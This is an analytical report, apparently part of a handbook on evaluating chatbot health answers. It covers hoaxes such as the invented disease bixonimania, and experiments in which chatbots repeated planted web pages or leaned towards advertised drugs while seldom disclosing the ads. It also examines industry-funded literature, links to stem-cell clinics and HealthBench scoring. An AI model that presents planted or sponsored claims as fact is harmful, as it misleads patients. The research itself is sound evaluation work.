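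Guerra and colleagues use an imaginary supplement called Ulvexa to illustrate what readers lose when they ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. A parent who searched for Ulvexa would see an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, and could learn something from the absence of hospitals and regulators without opening any of the pages. A parent who asked a chatbot whether Ulvexa is safe for a child might get several fluent paragraphs and a handful of links, much like a reply about paracetamol. The reply wouldn't show how many pages the model had found, or whether they all repeated one seller's claim.

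This account is plausible, but Guerra and colleagues didn't test it on readers, and lists of search results also mislead people. Golebiewski and boyd report that fewer than 3% of Bing searches led anyone past the first page, and several of their cases concern false or hateful material on that page. Guerra and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether AI answers are safer than ordinary search results. A written answer can also state that only one website mentions the supplement, which a list of results can't do.

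### Bixonimania

Osmanovic Thunström invented bixonimania, an illness that supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. She wanted to show her students how a loose mention of a condition on the web can lead a language model to present it as an established disease. Her team began publicizing bixonimania in early 2024 through two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature.

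The team made the papers easy to recognise as fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The second preprint, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in fifty "made-up individuals". Its abstract reports a stronger effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI. The funding statement acknowledges the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*, for its work in "advanced trickery".

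The same paper has everything a skimming reader looks for. It reports that pigmentation rose by 15% in the exposed group and by less than 2% in the control group, with a p-value below 0.001. It also has an ethics statement, a limitations section, a declaration of no conflicts of interest and nine references. A rater who applied the JAMA benchmarks literally would have to give it 4 out of 4, for named authors, sources, a date and disclosure. On the same benchmarks, ChatGPT's replies about primary aldosteronism, a real disease, had a median score of 0.

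Chatbots soon repeated the hoax. In April 2024, Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. The second preprint didn't appear until 6 May, so these replies relied on earlier material. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to illustrate the role of training data, but companies usually need months to train and release a model, so the replies more likely came from live search.

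How readily a chatbot suggested bixonimania depended on the question. Some replies were to people who had asked about it by name. When Osmanovic Thunström described only red or pink eyelids, the chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American quote or describe individual replies but give no rates, so the experiment shows that chatbots could repeat an obvious hoax, but not how often they did.

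*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in a peer-reviewed journal in November 2024, examined 250 patients in India with dark skin around the eyes. One sentence in its discussion calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and adds that research on the mechanism is under way. The rest of the study does not depend on that sentence, but chatbots could now cite a journal article that mentioned the disease. Osmanovic Thunström believes that this made the disease rank higher as a real condition.

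The article also shows the limits of checking references. A rater who checked a chatbot's citation of the article would have found a real journal, real dermatologists and a sentence that supported the reply. The rater would have discovered the hoax only by following the article's own reference to the preprint and reading it. The journal, Cureus, retracted the article in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' paper on 10 April 2026, nearly two years after posting it.

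Chatbots' answers had improved by March 2026, though unevenly. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* reports that ChatGPT labelled bixonimania "made-up" on 11 March but still occasionally described it as a "proposed subtype". Copilot called it "not widely recognized". A rater could give that phrase credit for mentioning uncertainty, even though it implies that some doctors recognise the disease.

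A correct answer about bixonimania today would be weak evidence that chatbots have become better at spotting hoaxes. The term now has a Wikipedia entry and wide press coverage, so a search turns up pages that explain the hoax. Search results for one of the political phrases that Golebiewski and boyd discuss also became more varied after journalists wrote about it. A fair test of newer models would require a made-up term that nobody has exposed yet.

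### Fifty-six invented topics

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, ran an experiment that does yield a rate. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published a single web page about each. These included a hair tool that supposedly cures headaches, an unfamiliar name for informed consent, and a new meaning for "dropsy", an old word for swelling caused by fluid. They then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which produced 504 answers. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

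Planted content appeared in 156 of the answers, or 31%. Of these, 144 repeated the content with a link, five repeated it without one, and seven only listed the page among their sources. The rate depends on which pages the researchers included. The 15 least visible pages never appeared, and the rate for the other 41 topics was 42.3%. Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter invented claims, because the researchers wrote every question to match a page they had planted.

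Planted content does less harm if the answer casts doubt on it. Of the 149 answers that repeated such content, 40 (26.8%) carried a warning or a hedge. The other 109, or 21.6% of all answers, repeated the invented content without expressing any doubt. Guerra and colleagues counted even mild phrases such as "not yet confirmed" as warnings, though a user might take that phrase to mean that confirmation is coming.

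The totals for the three models together show how much the user's tone mattered:

| Tone of the question | Answers with planted content | Warnings, where the answer repeated the content |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |
| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |

The tone of a question had no reliable effect on whether planted content appeared in the answer, and the data rule out a large one. Sceptical questions did draw more warnings, although the numbers are small. This is unhelpful for patients, because people who simply ask about a claim are less likely to be warned than people who already doubt it. It also complicates scoring, because two researchers who test the same chatbot on the same topic could reach different conclusions about its candour if one phrased the questions more sceptically.

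The type of question mattered more. Planted content appeared most readily when a question mentioned a recent real event, such as a trade fair, and least readily when it presupposed a conspiracy. Guerra and colleagues suggest that loaded questions may trigger safeguards, but they haven't tested this. If so, a neutral question about a treatment in the news may get less protection than one that assumes a cover-up.

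Results also varied widely by topic. The models cited the planted page in six of nine answers about the invented name for informed consent, but in one of nine about an invented name for rules on patients' data. After accounting for tone, model, visibility and the other recorded factors, Guerra and colleagues attribute about 37% of the remaining variation to unexplained differences between topics. The 504 answers therefore provide much less information than 504 independent tests would. Testing a chatbot on five or ten invented diseases could easily produce a much better or worse result by chance.

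Planted claims on health topics appeared in answers about as often as those on other topics, but the health claims were deliberately harmless. The team avoided actionable medical advice, drug recommendations and stories about hidden vaccine side effects, in case members of the public found the pages. Models might treat a planted claim about a real drug more carefully, but these results can't show whether they would.

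### Features that search and raters reward

When a chatbot answers from a web search, it selects the pages it will use before a rater sees the answer. Guerra and colleagues studied that selection separately, using ChatGPT and 282 difficult factual questions from BrowseComp, a public test of web search. The questions did not focus on health. For each question, the researchers compared the relevant pages ChatGPT retrieved with those it missed, noting which of 15 features each page had.

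The table lists six of these features beside the quality instruments. An odds ratio above 1 means pages with the feature had higher odds of retrieval. The link to the instruments is an inference, because Guerra and colleagues didn't use them to score any pages.

| Feature of the page | Odds ratio for retrieval | Nearest item in a quality instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate technical terms | 2.26 | None |
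| Statistics near the top | 2.11 | None, since DISCERN accepts any mention of a benefit |
| Citations in the text | 1.34 | Sources in DISCERN, the JAMA benchmarks and QUEST |
| Safety guidance | 1.25 | Risks in DISCERN |
| Named author or organisation, with dates | 0.88 | Authorship and currency in the JAMA benchmarks and QUEST |
| Fluent prose | 0.67 | Clarity in CLEAR, language in EQIP |

ChatGPT retrieved pages with citations and safety guidance more often, and raters also give marks for these features. Raters give marks for named authors and fluent writing too, but ChatGPT retrieved pages with those features less often. These are associations in one chatbot's behaviour, and the pages differed in many other ways, so adding statistics to a page wouldn't necessarily make ChatGPT more likely to retrieve it.

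If the pattern holds for health questions, citations would be counted twice. A searching chatbot would favour pages that cite sources, and a DISCERN rater would give its answers credit for linking to those pages. The page's selection and the rater's mark would look like two separate signs of quality, although both rest on the presence of citations and neither depends on whether the cited evidence is sound. Most of the planted pages in the main experiment contained statistics and citations, but their central claims were invented.

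Inside the data voids, these features made no detectable difference. Forty-six planted pages had technical terms, statistics, citations, safety guidance and an opening summary, and ten had none of them. With only ten pages in the second group, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. But the result makes sense, since the only page on a subject has no better pages to compete with.

### The BMJ Open audit

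Invented topics are an extreme case of scarcity. Nicholas Tiller and his colleagues tested five chatbots on real topics in February 2025, in an audit that BMJ Open published in April 2026. They classed 49.6% of 250 answers as problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, although Grok presented false balance on COVID-19 vaccines. They did worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition.

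This ranking may reflect the availability of good pages for the public as much as the state of the research. Health agencies have spent years rebutting myths about vaccines and cancer in plain language, so a model can draw on those corrections. Thin evidence could help explain the results for stem-cell treatments, many of which are untested, and marketing by clinics adds to the difficulty. It explains the nutrition results less well, because researchers have published an enormous amount about nutrition and the problem is more often that studies conflict.

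The wording of the questions could also explain why the chatbots did worse on some topics. The five chatbots gave 250 answers, which means there were 50 questions, or about ten per topic, and each topic had different ones. One question might be whether vaccines cause autism, and another which supplement improves endurance. The first has a well-known correct answer, while the second is worded as if some supplement works. If the questions on nutrition and athletic performance contained more assumptions like this, the chatbots would do worse on those topics even if the evidence were equally good. Using the same mix of open and closed questions for every topic would only partly fix this, because questions of the same form can still contain different assumptions.

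The audit therefore can't separate the effects of sparse evidence from those of question wording. Guerra and colleagues could separate the effects of tone and topic because they asked about every topic in all three tones. They didn't compare data voids with well-covered subjects, and they acknowledge that such a comparison would have the same problem, since two subjects differ in more than the amount of material about them.

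The 49.6% figure is still a useful warning about early-2025 models on subjects that attract misinformation, but it doesn't apply to health questions in general or to current models.

### Rare diseases

Prevalence looks like a cleaner measure of scarcity because researchers can look it up. If a model learns about diseases from what people have written, its accuracy should fall as diseases become rarer. Testing this requires questions with settled answers. Spinal muscular atrophy is inherited, so a reply that got this wrong would point to a gap in what the model had learned or found. A poor reply about exercise for people with the disease could come from the same gap or from a lack of research, and a single accuracy score would not separate the two causes.

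A disease's prevalence is only a rough guide to how much has been written about it. An active patient organisation or a new drug can lead to far more pages about one rare disease than about another that is equally rare. Researchers would do better to consider the number of independent sources on each question as well as the number of patients.

Quality scores are a poor substitute for such a test, because DISCERN has no rule that lowers a score when few people have written about a disease. ChatGPT 5.5's high score on achalasia, a rare swallowing disorder, is therefore weak evidence that its answers are accurate.

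*Bixonimania* describes its subject as "new and very rare", and gives this as the reason the evaluators had so little data. A chatbot that dismissed every condition with only a handful of sources would have rejected this hoax, but also genuine rare diseases that doctors know from a few case reports. Guerra and colleagues see the same difficulty with niche and emerging views, and think that distinguishing these from planted content may ultimately require human judgement.

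A patient with a genuine but little-studied disease needs a reply that treats the illness as real and explains how little has been written about it. Copilot's phrase "not widely recognized" would fairly describe such a disease, but it was misleading about bixonimania, an invented disease. A rater can't tell the two cases apart from the wording alone and has to trace the sources back to whoever first described the disease.

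## What happens when interested parties wrote most of the sources?

Anyone who traced bixonimania to its origin found an invented author and a fictional funder. But when interested parties wrote most of the literature, the references usually lead to real researchers who treated real patients. A rater who looks them up will find that they exist and support the reply. To see the problem, the rater would have to ask who ran the studies, who paid for them and which studies were never published.

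### How a literature becomes captured

Companies test their own products, often because nobody else will pay to do it. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a review of research on using suction to help wounds heal, notes that one manufacturer, KCI, sponsored about two thirds of the randomised trials. The reviewers had too little data to say how this affected the findings.

A research group that develops a treatment can also produce most of the research on it, and it has more than money at stake. Duke University ran trials of umbilical cord blood for children with autism. In Vice's *A controversial autism treatment is about to become a very big business*, the lead researcher reports measurable improvements in some children's communication, while the chief science officer of the Autism Science Foundation thinks it is too early to say the treatment helps. According to *Pay to Play*, a newsletter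 critical of the programme, the lead researcher obtained three patents on autism treatments in 2021, and parents paid substantial fees for access outside the trials. The people who know the treatment best also have the largest stake in it, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

Some clinics publish research on treatments they already sell. Science-Based Medicine's *For-profit stem cell clinics, universities, and pay-to-play clinical trials for autism* criticises a small study linked to the Stem Cell Institute, a for-profit clinic that claims to treat autism, multiple sclerosis, heart failure and other conditions. Only 14 children remained for assessment at 21 months. Even if the study is weak, it gives the clinic a paper to cite. McGill University's *The Parallel World of Fakery* describes other sellers who go further and set up their own journals, professional associations and medical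 boards.

Readers can't allow for an undisclosed conflict of interest. *The effectiveness of extra corporeal shock wave therapy for plantar heel pain* found that equipment makers had sponsored at least two trials in some form, which the published papers didn't make explicit. Both trials reported a significant benefit. A third trial declared that it had received its equipment from a company, and it found no significant effect. Six others left it unclear whether any conflict existed. Three trials are too few to establish a pattern, but a reader who relied on the published statements would have linked only the third to industry.

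People can also have a stake without standing to profit. The two medical societies that disagree about lingering Lyme symptoms have reputations and years of clinical practice tied to their positions, and patient groups have their members' experience. In *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), A4A Ontario, a group run by autistic people, calls replacing human connection with AI "at best a dystopian grift" and says its inbox is full of requests to review or share such products. A parent researching this kind of therapy could therefore find sellers on one side and committed opponents on the other. A4A Ontario may well be right, and its members know things about autism therapy that a trial wouldn't measure, but a chatbot that relied only on its page would give one side of a dispute.

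### The size of the sponsorship effect

The best evidence on how funding affects results comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies funded in other ways. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that these papers covered more than 8,000 trials. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in company-sponsored studies.

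| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, the first ratio would imply that about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the evidence for that ratio as moderate and the evidence for the ratio on conclusions as low. Results on harms came from only four papers and were too imprecise to show a difference.

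Company-sponsored studies were better than other studies at blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment), and the reviewers found no difference in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting. They concluded that the standard checks for bias can't explain the gap. TranspariMED (2017), summarising the review, mentions that sponsors can influence outcomes through how they frame the research question and which results they report. For example, a company might run a well-run trial against a placebo when doctors want to know whether the new drug is better than the old one.

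Company-sponsored trials may have more favourable results partly because companies pay for trials of products that already look promising, which would produce this gap without any bias. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies matched the studies' own results less often.

Later work has similar findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with industry funding, and the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. There is no independently funded group to compare these figures with. Favourable trials may also attract more citations, so the percentages are probably higher than for industry trials in general. They still matter for chatbots because other writers repeat the findings of much-cited trials. In orthopaedics, *Standalone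 interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis* cites an analysis of 100 randomised trials in which about 85% of the industry-funded trials had favourable results, a significantly higher share than among the others.

Sponsorship also affects the reference standards that raters use. If a panel bases its guideline on company trials that pass every standard check, a chatbot that repeats those trials' findings will agree with the guideline because both rely on the same sources, and a rater will mark the reply correct.

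### Links to clinics in answers about stem cells

Sources written by interested parties reach chatbot users through links as well as through research papers. In 2024, The Niche's *Google AI overviews on stem cells are a bust so far* described a single search about stem cells for cerebral palsy. The AI summary it returned was largely wrong and seemed to draw on a for-profit clinic in Ukraine. A team led by Jeremy Snyder, a professor of health sciences at Simon Fraser University, has since counted such links systematically in a study published in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*.

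Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026) describes how researchers asked six chatbots common questions about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Some questions were worded hopefully, such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" The team tested the chatbots from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto to see whether location mattered. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer.

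Businesses selling treatments supplied 23.4% of the links, which is about 1,180 in all. Research institutions supplied 49.1%, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and government and other public institutions 3.7%. For every link to a public body, the chatbots therefore gave about six to a seller. The chatbots differed enormously:

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit providers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
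| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

The simple average of these six shares is 19.6%, below the overall 23.4%, so the chatbots that relied more on sellers must have tended to give more links. All six could draw on the same web, so the range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that a company can greatly reduce its chatbot's reliance on sellers by changing how it selects pages.

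About 200 of the for-profit links (17.3%) led to clinics that don't offer stem cells. They sell applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that Snyder calls controversial, with mixed evidence of effectiveness. Nobody had asked the chatbots about it. The researchers believe these clinics wrote pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If so, the pages resemble the ones that experimenters planted in data voids, except that the clinics have something to sell. They have no obvious reason to exaggerate what stem cells can do, and may even warn parents against them, but their pages still bring parents to their own services.

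Snyder advises users to "look at the motivation of the people behind the link." A researcher scoring answers also needs to read the sentence beside the link, because a count of links leaves it out. A reply might cite a clinic's page to show what clinics charge for an unproven treatment, or it might repeat the clinic's claim that the treatment works. Either reply would add one for-profit link to the count. A reply with no such links can still overstate the evidence. Grok had the lowest share of for-profit links here, but it presented false balance on COVID-19 vaccines when Tiller and his colleagues tested it in February 2025.

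Sorting links by type of institution can also obscure conflicts of interest. A university that charges families for an experimental treatment counts as a research institution, as does a hospital running a trial that a manufacturer paid for. The half of the links that went to research institutions may therefore include some to interested parties.

In their audit, Tiller and his colleagues rated the text of the answers, which the link counts leave out, and stem cells were one of the weak areas. The two studies used different questions and were published months apart, so they can't show whether answers with more links to sellers were also less accurate. Testing that would require rating the text and classifying the links of the same answers.

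Raters could judge part of an answer about stem cells for autism without knowing whether the treatment works. The Week's *Unproven, experimental stem cell treatments for autistic children are on the rise* reports that most European countries restrict stem cell injections to clinical trials, and that India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2026 that doctors can't use them as a clinical treatment for autism. Parents need to know about these restrictions, and raters can check whether a reply that cites a clinic mentions them.

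### Do models notice who is behind a source?

*Under the Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI systems respond to persuasion, cites a 2011 finding that people find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded. A model that responded the same way could warn users when interested parties wrote most of the literature. Several experiments bear on whether models do this, but none varied a study's funding while keeping everything else the same.

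The most direct evidence on commercial influence comes from advertising. In a November 2026 study, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, with or without a real drug advertisement placed just before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases, they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. The advertisements were clearly labeled, but the models mentioned them in only 29.9% of a subset of free-text answers.

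The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. Often they only changed which of several appropriate treatments the models favored, so a physician rating a single answer would have found nothing wrong with it. The researchers could detect the influence only by comparing the answers with a second set.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 downloadable models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product. They measured how far each model's choice shifted when they attributed the tables to invented sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users, but repeating the claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference. The tables contained simple facts such as birth dates, and the models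 came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If newer models treat medical evidence the same way, a clinic could gain influence by publishing the same claim several times.

More recent models also have difficulty weighing research findings. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues showed models a series of real biological results and asked after each one how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones more often than chance, but the probabilities they gave were no more accurate overall than always answering 50%. The models tested tended to change their estimates by more than the evidence justified, and the order of the results affected their answers. Such overreaction would be harmful in a literature written mostly by interested parties, where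 one favourable paper follows another.

A retraction is a much clearer warning than a funding statement, because the journal has withdrawn the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models' training data ran well past that date. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of the articles as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%. When the models correctly identified a retraction, the reasons they gave for it were often wrong.

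Given full texts from a set of 34,070 sound articles, the models wrongly identified an article as retracted in only about 0.1% of usable answers. But they couldn't tell good papers from bad by their text. When Thelwall asked whether articles contained clear errors in method, all three models answered yes for most articles, and Gemma 3 did so for nearly all of them.

Chatbots with web access can check whether a paper has been retracted. A model that answers from training alone may present a retracted finding as valid, and *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example from OLMO-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Funding is harder to check than retraction, because there is no single notice showing that most of a literature comes from one company.

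### Scoring an answer from a captured literature

An invented drug for Jones' disease, the handbook's fictitious illness, can show how the quality instruments handle such an answer. Suppose that the maker of Zanderol paid for all three published trials of the drug, that the same two doctors ran them, and that the company never published a fourth trial, which found no benefit. The company also funds the main patient charity. A chatbot gives this reply:

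> In three randomised trials, people with Jones' disease who took Zanderol lost less lung capacity over a year than people who took a placebo (Adler, 2022; Adler, 2023; Brandt, 2025). A review of the trials reached the same conclusion (Adler and Brandt, 2025). Headaches are common, and a few people develop liver problems. Researchers don't yet know whether the benefit lasts beyond a year. Breathing exercises are another option.

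The reply ends with full references and the charity's telephone number. Unlike the answer about copper tablets, it describes papers that exist and reports them faithfully. A rater could mark it like this:

| Instrument and item | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN, sources | 5 of 5 | References beside the claims and in a list |
| DISCERN, dates | 5 of 5 | A year for every source |
| DISCERN, balance | 4 of 5 | Calm wording, several sources and an alternative |
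| DISCERN, further help | 5 of 5 | The charity's number |
| DISCERN, uncertainty | 5 of 5 | Unknown long-term benefit |
| JAMA benchmarks, disclosure | 0 or 1 of 1 | Depends on who runs the chatbot, not who paid for the trials |
| QUEST, attribution | 9 of 9 | Identifiable studies for most claims |
| QUEST, conflict of interest | 6 of 6 | No sales language |
| CLEAR, accuracy | 5 of 5 | Agreement with everything published |

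Of these items, only balance is likely to reflect the problem. A rater who noticed that two names account for every reference could lower the mark for balance to 2 or 3. The handbook's rule on setting aside the author seems to cover only the text itself, not the studies it cites, so the rater could do this. But the reply would lose only one or two points out of 80, and it would gain points on the items for sources, dates and further help by listing the company's trials and charity.

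Quality-rating instruments are better at identifying poor information in the original sales material than in a chatbot's summary of it. For example, among websites about cannabis for pain, those that sold cannabis products had the lowest DISCERN scores. A seller's page often contains promises and testimonials that signal its commercial purpose. A chatbot that summarises the page in neutral language removes those signs but keeps the claim, so the same instrument could score the summary higher than its source.

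The reply would be far more useful with one more sentence: "The manufacturer paid for all three trials, and nobody independent has repeated them." Adding it could raise the mark for balance by a point, but every other mark for content is already at its maximum. A reply that warns the patient therefore scores almost the same on these instruments as one that doesn't.

### Ten papers from one group

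The reply about Zanderol has four sources: three trials and a review that only restates them. The trials share their funder, their doctors and probably their methods, so a mistake in how the doctors measure lung capacity would affect all three. Repeating the study reduces the role of chance but wouldn't remove that mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a sound study finds a benefit 80% of the time if a treatment works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose also that each research group has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all its studies favourable, whatever the truth. A favourable study then has a probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82 if the treatment works and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145 if it doesn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5.7, the factor by which the study should raise a reader's odds that the treatment works. The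 same method gives the other figures:

| Evidence, all favourable | Factor by which the odds rise |
|---|---|
| One study | 5.7 |
| Two studies from the same group | 6.6 |
| Two studies from different groups | 32 |
| Ten studies from the same group | 2.0 |

A second study from the same group adds little, while one from another group multiplies the odds by 5.7 again. The figure for ten studies is lower than for one because even an effective treatment would produce ten favourable results in a row only about 11% of the time. A perfect record is therefore a reason to suspect a flaw or unpublished failures. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but any sizeable chance of a shared flaw limits how much one group's studies can prove.

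A rater can count groups instead of papers. Two papers may count as one source if they share patients, authors, a funder or a data set, and a review adds no new evidence if it only covers trials that the reply already cites. The same applies to critics. Snyder, who led the study of stem-cell links, has also worked on families' crowdfunding for such treatments with the bioethicist Leigh Turner, whom *Pay to Play* quotes on the fees at Duke. Their criticisms may be sound, but a chatbot that cited both men would not be citing two unconnected sources.

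### The case for citing interested sources

Excluding every source from an interested party would discard a lot of sound research. Even if sponsorship explained all of Cochrane's gap in results, about 79 of every 100 favourable company studies would still have been favourable with other funding (100 / 1.27). The drug and device industry also funds six times as many trials as the US federal government, according to Devji and Busse (2017) in *Cochrane in CORR*.

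For a rare disease, the only trials may be those run by a drug company. A chatbot that refused to cite them would have to tell the patient, falsely, that no evidence exists, and could put the patient off an effective drug. Patient organisations pose a similar problem, because for some conditions they hold the only registry or the only detailed account of living with the disease.

It is better to cite these sources and describe them accurately. A reply might say that two small trials found a benefit, that the manufacturer paid for both, and that no independent group has repeated them. The patient then knows about the drug and has a reason to be cautious. A rater can check each claim without deciding whether the drug works, although checking the last one requires searching for other studies.

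Some papers have no funding statement, as with several of the heel-pain trials. A chatbot shouldn't lose marks for failing to name a sponsor that the researchers never disclosed. But one that points out the missing statement deserves more credit than one that describes the trial as independent.

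## How does a physician-written rubric turn an answer into a score?

A physician writing a rubric for the question about Zanderol could award points, perhaps five, for telling the patient that the manufacturer funded all three trials, which a rater using one of the quality instruments could not do. This freedom is the main attraction of rubrics, but it makes the score depend on which criteria the writers thought of, how many points they gave each one, and who decides whether a reply meets them. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, is a good example because researchers have examined each of these steps.

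### From a conversation to a percentage

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. Some users are patients and others are health professionals. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports that a language model generated most of the conversations from situations physicians described, and that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the criteria. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a similar test in Chinese, counts 48,562 HealthBench criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

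Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A reply earns positive points for doing something helpful and negative points for an error or a danger. GPT-4.1 acts as the model grader and decides whether the reply meets each criterion, with no partial credit. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, set out the calculation:

score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

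Suppose that a physician wrote four criteria for the parent who asks whether exercise would help a child with spinal muscular atrophy, and that a reply meets all but one of them:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that research hasn't settled whether training helps or harms | +10 | Yes | 10 |
| Asks which type of the disease the child has | +7 | No | 0 |
| Recommends a physiotherapist who knows the disease | +5 | Yes | 5 |
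| Sets out a training programme without knowing the child's condition | −8 | Yes | −8 |
| **Total** | | | **7** |

The positive points add up to 22, so the score is 7 / 22, or about 32%. Without the training programme the reply would have scored 15 / 22, or 68%. Negative points don't count towards the denominator, so a reply that does everything right and nothing wrong gets 100%.

A reply that set out the programme and did nothing else would score −8 / 22, or −36%. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to zero before averaging. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical tests for AI, scores a later version of HealthBench by averaging first and limiting only the final figure. Raising each negative score to zero makes an occasionally dangerous chatbot look better than it is. If a chatbot gave one perfect reply and one that scored −36%, its average would be 50% under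 Ravichandran and colleagues' method and 32% under *InclusionMed*'s.

One HealthBench rubric shows how much of a score can depend on a single sentence. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient has a joint bleed that won't stop and that the patient's blood pressure is falling. A reply gets 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for recommending fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor, and it loses 10 for not directing the clinician to emergency help. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work for the company Synduct, report that their assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose and never mentioned calling for help. It scored −3 out of 25, which was raised to zero. Telling the clinician to call for help in the first two sentences would have brought the score to 17 out of 25, or 68%. Giving that much weight to calling for help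 is reasonable in an emergency, but the physician who wrote the rubric chose the weight, and another physician might have given more to the treatment.

### Criteria for one conversation and for many

The criterion on clotting factor is useful only for that patient, and nearly all HealthBench criteria are likewise specific to one conversation. The exceptions are 34 consensus criteria, which OpenAI set in advance and several physicians validated. They cover behaviour that matters in many conversations, such as sending someone to emergency care or hedging when the answer is uncertain. The 3,671 conversations with at least one of these criteria form a subset called HealthBench Consensus. Another subset, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 conversations that models handled badly.

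When evidence is sparse, a consensus criterion can award points for admitting uncertainty. Only a criterion written for the specific conversation can award points for describing that uncertainty correctly, for example by noting that the doubts about exercise in spinal muscular atrophy concern types II and III. Consensus criteria are therefore easier to apply across topics but contain much less medical detail.

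### HealthBench Professional and current scores

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional in April 2026. It has 525 cases in which clinicians ask a chatbot for help with their work. Each case has its own physician-written rubric. The table compares scores from a 2025 OpenAI chart with those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), all on a 0–100 scale. The figures in brackets are adjusted for length.

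| Test | o3 (2025) | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 59.8 | 58.4 (56.5) | 55.6 (57.0) | 56.9 (58.3) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.6 | 33.8 (31.5) | 31.1 (33.1) | 34.2 (36.6) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 92.8 | 95.7 (95.6) | 95.3 (95.5) | 95.4 (95.5) |
| HealthBench Professional | – | 57.2 (51.8) | 64.1 (60.5) | 68.2 (64.7) |

Long replies have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a model can raise its score by writing more without becoming more useful. OpenAI therefore deducts points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies. On HealthBench Professional, the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score by about 3.5 points. On the original HealthBench, the rate is 2.99 points. GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, had the highest raw score on that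 benchmark in the system card (58.7), but GPT-6 Astra leads after the adjustment.

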